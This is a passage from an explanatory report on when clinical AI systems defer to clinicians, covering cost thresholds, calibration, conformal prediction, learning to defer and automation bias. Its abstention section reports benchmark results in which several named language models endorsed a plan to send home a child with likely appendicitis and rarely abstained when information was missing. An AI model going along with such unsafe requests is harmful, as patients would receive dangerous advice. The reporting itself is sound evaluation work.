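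Repeating the test also takes staff time and delays any referral. Suppose the staff time counts as 0.5 points, and the delay does 10 points of harm if she is seriously ill and the second reading leads to a referral. The chance of that is 3.3%, so the delay adds 0.33 points on average. These additions bring the total for repeating the test to 2.7 points, compared with 4.5 for reassurance and 5 for referral, so the nurse should repeat it.

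The more harmful the delay, the narrower the range of risks for which this is true:

| Harm of the delay | Repeating is best when the risk is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% and 13.3% |
| 10 | 1.6% and 10.7% |
| 30 | 2.1% and 7.7% |
| 50 | 3.0% and 6.0% |
| 70 | Never |

When an illness worsens within minutes, a second reading may waste time even if it is accurate. When the delay does little harm, a patient with a 10% risk should have the second reading before the system decides whether to refer them.

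These calculations assume the second oximeter is as good as the designers think. If both devices miss 54% of seriously ill people, the patient's risk is 8.7% and repeating the measurement has an expected loss of 6.2 points. The system should then refer her immediately, which has an expected loss of 5. If the second device also repeats the first one's error, the nurse learns nothing from the second reading, and the patient needs an arterial blood sample instead.

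The calculation also sorts readings into "low" and "normal", which discards information. For example, readings of 95% and 99% may both count as normal, but 95% is less reassuring. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds lead to too little testing when a test gives a continuous value, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Repeating the reading is therefore probably worthwhile over a somewhat wider range than the table shows.

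### Asking the patient more questions

Asking a question usually takes less time and fewer resources than running a test. Asking the breathless patient when her breathlessness started, or whether lying down makes it worse, takes seconds and needs no equipment. But questions help only if patients answer them and the system uses the answers.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this so far, with 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The user led the conversation in the basic version, as in most consumer chatbots. Two versions covered the standard topics from medical training, such as when the symptoms started and what makes them worse. The other two chose their own questions, and one of these updated its list of possible diagnoses after every answer.

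The researchers then asked users which diagnosis a clinician had given them, and checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The diagnosis was on the list in 77.5% of cases for the versions with standard topics and 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic version, though it isn't clear whether this means percentage points.

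Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers scored the conversations. According to the appendix, the basic version was not specifically instructed to end with a list of diagnoses, although the methods section describes such an instruction. A conversation without a list can't be credited with the right diagnosis, even if the user provided all the necessary information. The researchers generated the missing lists afterwards for one supplementary analysis, but the main comparison may reflect both better questions and more complete answers.

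Only 1,228 users reported a usable diagnosis, and the researchers had no medical records to check these diagnoses against. The chatbot also got better results than clinicians who read the same conversations, but Breda and Sunshine (2026) acknowledge in Google's summary that those clinicians couldn't ask their own questions. The study therefore supports interviewing patients but doesn't establish that a chatbot interviews them better than a doctor does.

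Some conversations failed even though the chatbot asked questions. One user typed only "Fatigue", and the chatbot replied with a list of questions about how long it had lasted, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms. The user answered "Headache". The clinician's diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, but the clinical reviewers judged that the conversation didn't contain enough information to support that diagnosis. Asking fewer questions, one at a time, might have worked better.

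Breda's team also compared the chatbot's diagnoses with the users' Fitbit data and found, for example, that heart rate and sleep tended to change around the time of a respiratory infection. But they didn't test whether asking users about conflicts between the data and their own accounts would resolve those conflicts or improve the diagnosis. A similar experiment could test this by having the chatbot ask about each conflict, such as when a user reports sleeping well but the watch recorded hours awake.

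People can also misunderstand or ignore a good answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what level of care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

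| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models could produce most of the correct answers, but they lost much of that advantage in conversation with people.

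In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73% of the time, depending on the model, so participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and the conditions participants chose weren't much more likely to be correct.

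SymptomAI's questions address only the first of these losses, since the study scored the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it. A deferral system that estimates the risk correctly could still fail if its advice to see a doctor is the fourth item in a long reply, which is another reason for it to contact the clinician directly.

Simulated patients are a poor substitute for testing this with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results in individual scenarios barely predicted how well people did. The trial used models from 2024 and participants acting out invented cases, so the exact percentages may not apply to worried patients using current chatbots. But better models don't automatically solve the problem, since those in the trial already did very well on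 their own.

### Deferring on risk, uncertainty or contradiction

A system could defer when the risk is high, when it is unsure of the diagnosis, or when the evidence contains an unresolved contradiction. These rules often disagree. In the table, the risk rule defers above 5%, and the uncertainty rule defers when the system is less than 80% sure either way:

| Patient | Risk | Risk rule | Uncertainty rule | Contradiction rule |
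|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless, normal reading | 4.5% | Reassure | Reassure | Defer |
| Not breathless, low reading | 16.1% | Defer | Reassure | Defer |
| Breathless, low reading | 53.5% | Defer | Defer | Reassure |

Under the uncertainty rule, the system reassures the second patient because it estimates an 84% chance that she isn't seriously ill. That would be reasonable if missing a serious illness were no worse than making an unnecessary referral, but a 16% chance of serious illness is well above the threshold for referral. Under the contradiction rule, the system reassures the third patient because her symptoms and reading agree, even though she is probably seriously ill. Nobody should use the contradiction rule by itself, but it could be a useful addition to the risk rule.

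Applying the rules to all 10,000 patients lets us compare the consequences of each rule. In the last column, the oximeters miss 54% of seriously ill people instead of 27%, but the system still uses the 27% figure, so it makes the same decisions as before.

| Rule | Referred | Seriously ill missed | Total cost | Total cost with biased oximeters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,315 | 135 | 20,075 | 32,900 |
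| Uncertainty | 409 | 281 | 30,145 | 37,840 |
| Contradiction | 2,697 | 273 | 40,785 | 38,220 |
| Risk or contradiction | 3,106 | 54 | 20,930 | 26,060 |
| Risk, plus a second reading for breathless patients with a normal one | 1,545 | 76 | 16,800 | 28,360 |

If the oximeters are as good as the system assumes, referring every contradiction as well as every high-risk patient costs 4% more than using the risk rule alone, but if they are biased, it costs 21% less. The extra referrals protect against a mistake in the system's probabilities, and they are worthwhile if the designers think there is more than an 11% chance of a bias this large. The evidence that oximeters are biased on dark skin is strong enough that this seems a reasonable precaution, though the size of the bias varies between devices.

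A second reading performs best when the oximeters work properly, and it still does better than the risk rule when they are biased. But the last row assumes that the two readings' errors are independent, which is least likely when skin colour causes the bias. A sensible procedure is to look first for easily obtained, independent evidence, and to defer to a clinician if the contradiction remains.

The advantage would disappear if the system flagged too many false contradictions. Pugh and colleagues' detector, for example, labelled most discrepancies as gaps in the record, and referring every gap would overwhelm a clinic. The calculation also assumes that the system detects every contradiction, which no current system does.

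### Limited clinician capacity

At a threshold of 5%, the system refers 1,315 of the 10,000 patients, but a clinic may have room for only 1,000. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule for a fixed number of referrals has the same form as Chow's: the system ranks patients by expected harm and refers from the top. The clinic would see all 409 breathless patients with low readings, then 591 of the 906 with low readings who aren't breathless. Those 591 could be chosen at random, since the system gives all 906 the same risk, but a clinic would do better to ask the 906 another question.

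The capacity limit raises the effective threshold from 5% to 16.1%. Each extra appointment would then prevent about 16 points of harm, compared with the 5 points counted against it, which is a good argument for hiring another clinician. Without a stated threshold, this shortage would be easy to overlook, because a system set to defer the top 10% always appears to match the clinic's capacity.

Demand also changes from hour to hour. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system that can send difficult questions to a queue of experts. They prove that the system should defer when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the full cost of deferral, including the extra waiting it causes. In the notation used here, the referral cost *r* rises as the queue grows.

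For example, if waiting does each patient 0.1 points of harm every ten minutes and a clinician finishes a case every 20 minutes on average, the tenth patient in the queue waits about 200 minutes. That wait adds 2 points of harm to the referral, which raises the threshold from 5% to 7%. For the twentieth patient, the threshold is 9%. The system would therefore refer the breathless patient with an 8.7% risk if they were tenth in the queue, but not if they were twentieth. If more patients are likely to arrive, the threshold should be higher still, because each referral also delays them.

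Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, not patients, and assumed that the experts are always right. Dang (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, points out that clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate when tired. Fatigue would raise *m* while the queue raises *r*, so the threshold would be much higher for an exhausted night shift than for a rested morning one.

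Referring fewer patients when doctors are busy may reduce total harm, but two patients with the same symptoms and risk will then get different answers depending on when they ask. A patient whom the system would have referred at a quieter time should at least get different advice from a low-risk patient. The system could book her the next day's first appointment or check on her again in two hours, but it shouldn't tell her she is fine just because the doctors are busy.

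### Red flags

Some findings should bypass the calculation. A sudden, extremely severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain, and a system shouldn't reassure the patient just because it estimated the risk at 4% instead of 6%. The harm of missing such a bleed is much higher than 100 points on this scale. If it is 1,000, the threshold is 0.5%, and few systems can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.7%. A fixed rule is therefore safer when even the lowest plausible risk is above the threshold.

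A fixed rule also gives more consistent answers. In Bean and colleagues' trial, two participants described very similar symptoms of this type of bleed to a chatbot, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A rule for sudden severe headache would have sent both to hospital, as long as the software recognised both descriptions.

The Bristol system for patients recovering from surgery already treats breathlessness at rest this way. Even slight breathlessness prompts advice to contact a health professional the same day, and no oximeter reading can cancel that advice. The hypothetical breathless patient would get this advice whether her risk was 4.5% or 8.7%. This makes sense shortly after major surgery, when clots and infections are common, but might produce too many calls in the general population.

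Red flags need their own route to a clinician. In Saketos and colleagues' model, a full queue makes deferral impossible, which would be unacceptable for a suspected heart attack. Red flags also have to be few and specific. If 30% of patients have at least one, the list acts as a second, uncalculated threshold and uses up the appointments that the first threshold was meant to allocate.

### Who sets the costs

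Somebody has to decide how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed illness, and people can reasonably disagree about this value judgement. With *L* at 100, a patient who lives next door to the clinic might set *r* at 2, which gives a threshold of 2%. A hospital manager who includes staff costs might set it at 10, which gives a threshold of 10%. The breathless patient would get a referral under the first threshold but not the second, even if everyone agreed that her risk was 4.5%.

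Even the type of cost to consider is open to dispute. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained that the best cutoff for a diagnostic test depends on whether the doctor is concerned with health costs, financial costs or how much information the test provides. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original threshold model for leaving out the decision-maker's values and preferences. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* discusses combining the clinician's estimate of the probability of disease with the patient's own valuation of her current health.

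The argument for letting patients set the threshold is that they suffer the consequences of a missed illness. A woman who cares for a disabled child might accept a higher risk to avoid a day in hospital, while another patient might want every possible check. But each referral also makes other patients wait longer. If everyone chose to be referred at a 1% risk of illness, the queue could delay treatment for the sickest patients.

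A hospital that is short of staff benefits from a high threshold for deferring, as does a company that charges for each case its software completes without a clinician. A developer worried about lawsuits may prefer a low threshold that sends almost everyone to a doctor. None of them should set the costs alone or keep them secret.

Designers may not be able to avoid the dispute by copying what doctors do. *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds* (1992), which examined how physicians diagnose coronary artery disease from treadmill tests, concludes that factors other than the probability of disease may affect their decisions. A threshold inferred from past referrals could therefore reflect habits, financial pressures or prejudice as well as a considered view of the harms. If doctors used to dismiss some patients' pain, the software would learn to count missing those patients' illnesses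 as a minor harm.

Instead of setting *L* and *r*, a clinic can set a maximum error rate or a number of referrals. Franc and colleagues describe these options for cases where the harms are hard to compare, such as lost lives and lost money. These limits are easier to discuss in a meeting, but they still imply a ratio between the harms. The clinic that can refer only 1,000 of its 10,000 patients is acting as if a missed illness were as bad as about six referrals, even if its staff would not endorse that ratio.

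As a reasonable compromise, a public body or a hospital committee that includes patients could publish a default ratio for each use, and patients could still ask for a clinician when their risk is below the threshold. Martha's Rule already gives hospital patients and their families a similar right. As with Martha's Rule, people who know about the option and feel able to use it would benefit most, so the default still has to be acceptable for everyone else.

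## Choosing which cases to defer

A threshold based on the consequences of each decision needs a reliable probability, but a neural network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that may not match how often the network is right.

### Confidence and calibration

The simplest way to choose cases is to defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a cutoff. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting larger groups more heavily. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points, or 0.10.

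Good calibration alone doesn't identify the cases to defer. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% of answers that are wrong. Another model might report too much confidence and still rank cases well. That ranking is enough for a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, but referring everyone with a risk above 5% requires accurate probabilities.

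In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) compared two ways of getting a probability from the same medical image model, Google's MedGemma. One version wrote its answer as text. The researchers asked it to state its confidence too, but it did not do so in any of its 726 test answers, so they calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the words in each possible answer. The other version, OmniMed-Jev, received a list of possible answers and learned to assign each one a probability.

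| Task | Calibration error, text version | Calibration error, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying organs and tissues | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Estimating heart function or a retinal score | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The two versions differed clearly in accuracy only on counting, where the text version did better, so OmniMed-Jev's advantage was in its confidence. Some of that advantage may come from denser training. Both versions learned from the same 23,558 images, but OmniMed-Jev's training split the images' labels into 155,729 separate decisions.

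Tang and Chen also measured the error rate when each version answered only its most confident cases. For the chest X-ray findings, the rate averaged over all cutoffs was 0.247 for the text version and 0.013 for OmniMed-Jev. OmniMed-Jev's rate was probably lower because it made fewer mistakes overall, as the test used yes-or-no questions about each finding, while the text version had learned to write a list of findings. OmniMed-Jev didn't seem to be better at identifying its own mistakes, since its score on a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers was lower, at 0.010 compared with 0.078.

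Calibration can also be good on average but poor for some patients. Tang and Chen cite work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues (2026) in which abstention was harmful for under-represented conditions even though the overall calibration error looked small. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. A hospital therefore can't assume a cutoff chosen in cardiology will work in dermatology.

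### When a stricter cutoff backfires

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that a stricter confidence cutoff is guaranteed to make the remaining answers more accurate only if the answers in any band of confidence are no more accurate than the answers above it. Suppose a model is right 88% of the time when its confidence is between 70% and 90%, but only 80% when its confidence is higher. Raising the cutoff from 70% to 90% would defer the better answers and keep the worse ones. Two of the models in Restrepo and colleagues' swapping experiments showed a similar reversal.

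Doku tested confidence cutoffs on film ratings, online shopping and hospital triage records. They worked well when the uncertainty came from missing data, as with a new user who had rated few films, but did worse when circumstances had changed. On film ratings split by date, confidence based on the number of past ratings produced as many reversals as abstaining at random. Basing confidence on the disagreement between several models, or on how recent the data was, reduced the reversals from three to one or two.

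Doku didn't test contradictory evidence, which probably has more in common with changed circumstances than with missing data. A patient's record can be complete but contain a wrong result, and a confidence score based on the amount of data would still be high.

Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence score to patients from unfamiliar settings as to textbook cases. His account is anecdotal.

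### Agreement across repeated answers

A system can also run a language model several times on the same case and use the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. If seven of ten answers are "pulmonary embolism" and three are "pneumonia", the agreement is 70%. The software has to count "a clot in the lung" as pulmonary embolism too, so some methods group the answers by meaning first. They can then calculate the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

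$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.88 for a split of seven to three, and 1 for an even split between two diagnoses.

For image classifiers, researchers vary the network instead. They can train several networks from different random starting points (an *ensemble*) or randomly switch off parts of one network on each run (*dropout*). If the outputs vary a lot, the system defers.

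Running a model repeatedly on the same case reveals answers that depend on chance, but not mistakes the model makes every time. If it ignores the oximeter reading in all ten runs, its answers may agree perfectly.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right diagnosis. For a guarantee of 90%, a simple version works as follows:

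1. Take 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known. They must not be patients on whom the model trained.
2. Give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

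If the model gives a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 20% of a clot and 10% of heart failure, the set contains pneumonia and the clot. If it gives another patient a 93% probability of pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. The system can answer when the set contains one diagnosis and defer when it contains more.

The guarantee works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cutoff comes from the model's past performance. But it applies to the average patient. Suppose that 5% of patients have contradictory evidence, and that the set contains the right diagnosis for 52% of them and for 92% of everyone else. The average is still 90%:

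$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 52\% = 90\%$$

Among 10,000 patients, 500 have contradictory evidence, and for 240 of those 500, the system's set of possible diagnoses leaves out the right one. Some of those sets may contain only a single, wrong diagnosis, and the system wouldn't defer those cases to a clinician.

One solution is to calculate a separate cutoff for contradictory cases. These cases would then have their own 90% guarantee and usually larger sets, so the system would defer more of them. This requires a reliable way to detect contradictions and enough past contradictory cases with known diagnoses.

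The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble past ones. If a hospital buys different oximeters or starts seeing sicker patients, the old cutoff may no longer give 90% coverage. Tang and Chen cite Mehrtens and colleagues (2023), who show that when clinical data changes, conformal guarantees are weaker than they appear.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested language models on medical exam questions using conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers to each question. Accuracy was generally lower when these sets were larger, which supports using set size to choose which cases to defer. But adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing important information from the question. Part of this may be mechanical, since the extra option is one more answer the set can include. Still, the small effect of removing essential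 facts is a poor sign for deferral based on set size.

### Learning to defer

A confidence cutoff is based only on the model's mistakes, but deferral is useful only if the clinician is likely to do better. In *learning to defer*, training uses both the model's and the clinician's past errors. Doku traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018), who presented deferral as a way to make a model and a person working together more accurate and fair. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a training method with a mathematical guarantee.

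For each case *x*, let *e<sub>S</sub>*(*x*) be the system's chance of error and *e<sub>C</sub>*(*x*) the clinician's. The decision *d*(*x*) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs *r*, the aim is to minimise the average of:

$$(1-d(x))\,e_S(x) + d(x)\,\bigl(e_C(x)+r\bigr)$$

The best rule is to defer when the system's chance of error is greater than the clinician's chance of error plus *r*. With *r* at 0.05, the results for four invented types of case are:

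| Case | System's stated chance of error | System's real chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Confidence rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pneumonia | 2% | 2% | 3% | Answer | Answer |
| Breathless, normal oximeter reading | 9% | 9% | 2% | Defer | Defer |
| Faint shadow on an X-ray | 30% | 30% | 28% | Defer | Answer |
| Text that contradicts the X-ray | 3% | 15% | 4% | Answer | Defer |

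The confidence rule defers when the stated chance of error is above 5%. With 100 patients of each type, each rule defers 200 patients, but the confidence rule leads to 47 errors and the learned rule to 38.

In the third row, the learned rule lets the system answer because a clinician would do hardly any better. The system can recommend another scan or a specialist only if its designers include these as options.

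In the fourth row, the learned rule corrects the model's overconfidence, but it can do this only if its training data includes enough similar contradictions. If one X-ray in 500 has the wrong patient's text attached, a training set of 10,000 X-rays contains about 20 examples, spread over many diseases.

A neural network can't learn this rule directly, because a small change in its weights usually leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag's solution was to add "defer" to the list of diagnoses and train the network with a smoother measure of error. In its basic form, this is:

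$$-\log p_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[\text{clinician right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

Here *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability the network gives to the correct diagnosis, and *p*<sub>defer</sub> is the probability it gives to deferring. The second term counts only when the clinician was right, so training raises the "defer" output for cases the clinician tends to diagnose correctly. Suppose 70 of 100 similar patients have pneumonia and 30 have a clot, and the clinician diagnoses 90 of the 100 correctly. The ideal outputs for "pneumonia", "clot" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 to 30 to 90, so the network defers because that output is the largest.

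To train such a system, a hospital needs cases with a known diagnosis and a clinician's independent answer. It also needs to know how clinicians perform on the cases they will receive. Their past error rate may underestimate their errors on these cases, because telling clinicians that a system has abstained can change their decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an increase in missed diagnoses when clinicians were told this.

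### CoDoC and later tests

Google DeepMind's CoDoC, from 2023, took a simpler approach that could work with an existing diagnostic model. It tuned a range of the model's confidence scores within which a clinician should make the diagnosis (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*). For example, a hospital might find that clinicians do better than the model when its score for cancer is between 0.2 and 0.7, and defer only those cases. This kind of method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it can't catch mistakes when the score is outside the range.

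Wundram and Baumgartner tested whether more elaborate training improves on an uncertainty cutoff. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty methods on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They measured each method's accuracy on the images it didn't defer. This accuracy should rise as a system defers more images, if it chooses the right ones.

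As the two learned methods deferred more images, their accuracy rose at first, then began to fall at about 15% deferred for one and about 40% for the other. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Three of the uncertainty methods, including the network's ordinary confidence score, improved steadily as they deferred more. Dropout got steadily worse, so measuring uncertainty doesn't always help.

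The researchers then added blur or noise to the images to simulate data unlike the training set. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only two uncertainty methods still worked as expected, and one of them produced such small uncertainty values that choosing a cutoff would be impractical. SWAG, which compares many slightly different versions of one trained network, performed best overall. On photographs from a different camera, no model classified glaucoma well enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

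This is good evidence against those two learned methods, but weaker evidence against learning to defer in general. The training used a fixed penalty for deferring instead of real clinicians' answers, so the methods couldn't learn which images clinicians read better than the model. Learning that is the main reason to use learning to defer.

### Deferring with optional AI guidance

Collab-CXR contains real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI assistance. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used it to train a system with three options for each possible finding: the AI answers alone, a radiologist answers alone, or a radiologist answers after seeing the AI's output.

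| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| Learning to defer, without guidance | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, with optional guidance | 97.5% |

The best version deferred 38.2% of cases. It also did better than ordinary learning to defer on two larger datasets, but the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the guided radiologists' answers for those datasets.

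The system may have reached 97.5% with a very simple rule. A version given only the name of the possible finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and nothing about the patient's X-ray, also reached 97.5%, and adding image features never raised the best result. The system had therefore learned which reader to use for each type of finding rather than which patients were difficult. This could still be useful, but it wouldn't help when a particular patient's evidence is contradictory.

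It is also surprising that adding one option, with an average accuracy of only 92.3%, improved the result by more than five points. This can happen if guidance greatly improves accuracy on some findings and reduces it on others. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinary version failed because it overfitted a fairly small dataset. They also had to combine the readings of up to ten radiologists into one "expert", whereas an AI in a hospital would defer to whoever is on duty. I would want to see the result repeated with individual radiologists before relying on the size of the improvement.

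### Whether language models abstain when they should

Language models can also abstain by answering "I don't know" or asking for help. Several 2026 benchmarks test this by removing the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions, so abstaining is the only right response.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would abstain when every diagnosis offered was wrong. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, each with three wrong diagnoses and one way to abstain, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. When that option was changed to "I don't know", it abstained in only 25% of cases, the rate expected from random guessing. With "I need assistance", it abstained in 20%. Asking for assistance is the closest of the three to deferral, so a system that relies on the model to ask for a clinician may rarely defer.

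Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, found that models rarely abstained even when they were shown only the answer options and not the question. Larger models were better at finding the correct answer when it was present, but their ability to abstain did not improve as much.

OmniMed-Jev is well calibrated but has a similar problem. Its probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed answers. When Tang and Chen removed the correct answer, the model chose a plausible runner-up. They present this as a sign of robustness, but a clinic would want the system to defer.

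Machcha and colleagues kept the answers but removed important facts from the questions. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was appropriate for 77.55% of a sample of these questions. The model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where abstaining was appropriate, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them appropriate. The researchers conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but if it had abstained at random, about 78% of its abstentions would have been appropriate.

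Exam questions with the correct answer removed are artificial, since doctors don't usually choose from a list of wrong diagnoses. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Bedi and Shah, 2026) therefore also tested five models on open-ended health questions, counting how often a model gave a definite answer when it should have asked for more information, abstained, refused or sent the person to a clinician.

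| Type of question | Inappropriate answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Exam questions without a correct option | 55–81% |
| Too little information, no obvious danger | 73–96% |
| Too little information, signs of urgency | 5–36% |
| Questions designed to provoke unsafe advice | 59–91% |

The models were much more cautious when a question contained signs of urgency. This is worrying when symptoms and measurements disagree, because a reassuring measurement can make an urgent case look harmless. A normal oximeter reading might move a breathless patient from the third row to the second, though the study didn't test this.

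One of the provocative questions did contain a conflict. It described a five-year-old with fever and several signs of appendicitis, then asked the model to write notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but still went along with the plan, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

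Instructing the models to abstain when uncertain, and to ask questions or escalate where necessary, reduced how often they answered exam questions that had no correct answer from about 70% to 48% on average. For four of the five models, accuracy on questions that did have a correct answer fell by only about one percentage point. The instruction is easy to add and seems worthwhile, but the models still answered almost half of the unanswerable questions.

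### Why confidence misses contradictions

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model defers when two sources contradict each other. Confidence is probably a poor basis for deferral in that situation, because a conflict can lower a model's confidence only if both sources affect its answer.

Suppose a note suggests fluid around the lungs, but the X-ray looks clear. Starting from even odds, the note alone raises the probability of fluid to 95%, a likelihood ratio of 19. The X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so a model that uses both gives a probability of 68% and defers under a 90% confidence cutoff. A model with strong text dominance ignores the X-ray and answers with 95% confidence. The more a model ignores the X-ray, the less its confidence reflects the conflict.

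The swapping experiments by Restrepo and colleagues fit this explanation, since calibration got worse when the text contradicted the image. But even a model that uses both sources correctly can be confident when they conflict, as with the breathless patient's 4.5% risk.

A system could instead run the model separately on each source and defer when the answers disagree. This prevents the text from hiding the image, but it can produce a lot of false alarms. With GPT-5's accuracy in Restrepo's experiments (83% from the text alone, 67% from the X-ray alone) and independent errors, the two answers would disagree in about 39% of ordinary cases:

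$$0.83 \times 0.33 + 0.17 \times 0.67 \approx 0.39$$

Deferring every case where the two answers disagree would catch two thirds of the mistakes in the text-only answers, but in most of the deferred cases the text-only answer would have been right. The system could defer fewer cases by counting a disagreement only when the model is confident in both answers. This would work only if the model's confidence in each answer were well calibrated.

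Some existing systems calculate part of what such a rule needs: OA-MAP produces a conflict score, and Verily's detector finds discrepancies. But no published clinical study appears to have tested a system that defers because it has detected a contradiction, although a small or recent study could be easy to miss.

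## What happens after the system defers

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral by combining answers that a model and a group of clinicians gave separately. This assumes that clinicians who receive a deferred case decide as they would without the AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

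### The respiratory failure experiment

Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have one, several or none of them. The cases included a written history, examination findings, blood results and a chest X-ray, so they combined clinicians' text with measurements, but the researchers didn't select them for contradictions. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

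Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. For the other half, the software withheld the scores most likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the deferral was much more accurate than a real system could achieve. Only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right.

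For the conditions on which the model was usually wrong, the results were:

| What the clinician saw | Treatment accuracy | Necessary treatments missed | Unnecessary treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A deferral message instead | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the necessary treatments, compared with 31% without AI. That increase was statistically significant, while the difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance.

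Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the model hadn't found the condition, although they all had to confirm beforehand that a deferral expressed no opinion. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. If there is a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. The second explanation applies only when a system defers part of a case. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022), participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

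The increase in missed treatments occurred mainly among clinicians who had never used decision support software at work. Their rate rose from 30% to 43%, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had used it. Clinicians may learn from experience what a deferral means, but this comparison was exploratory and had no significance tests. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so the difference may have another cause.

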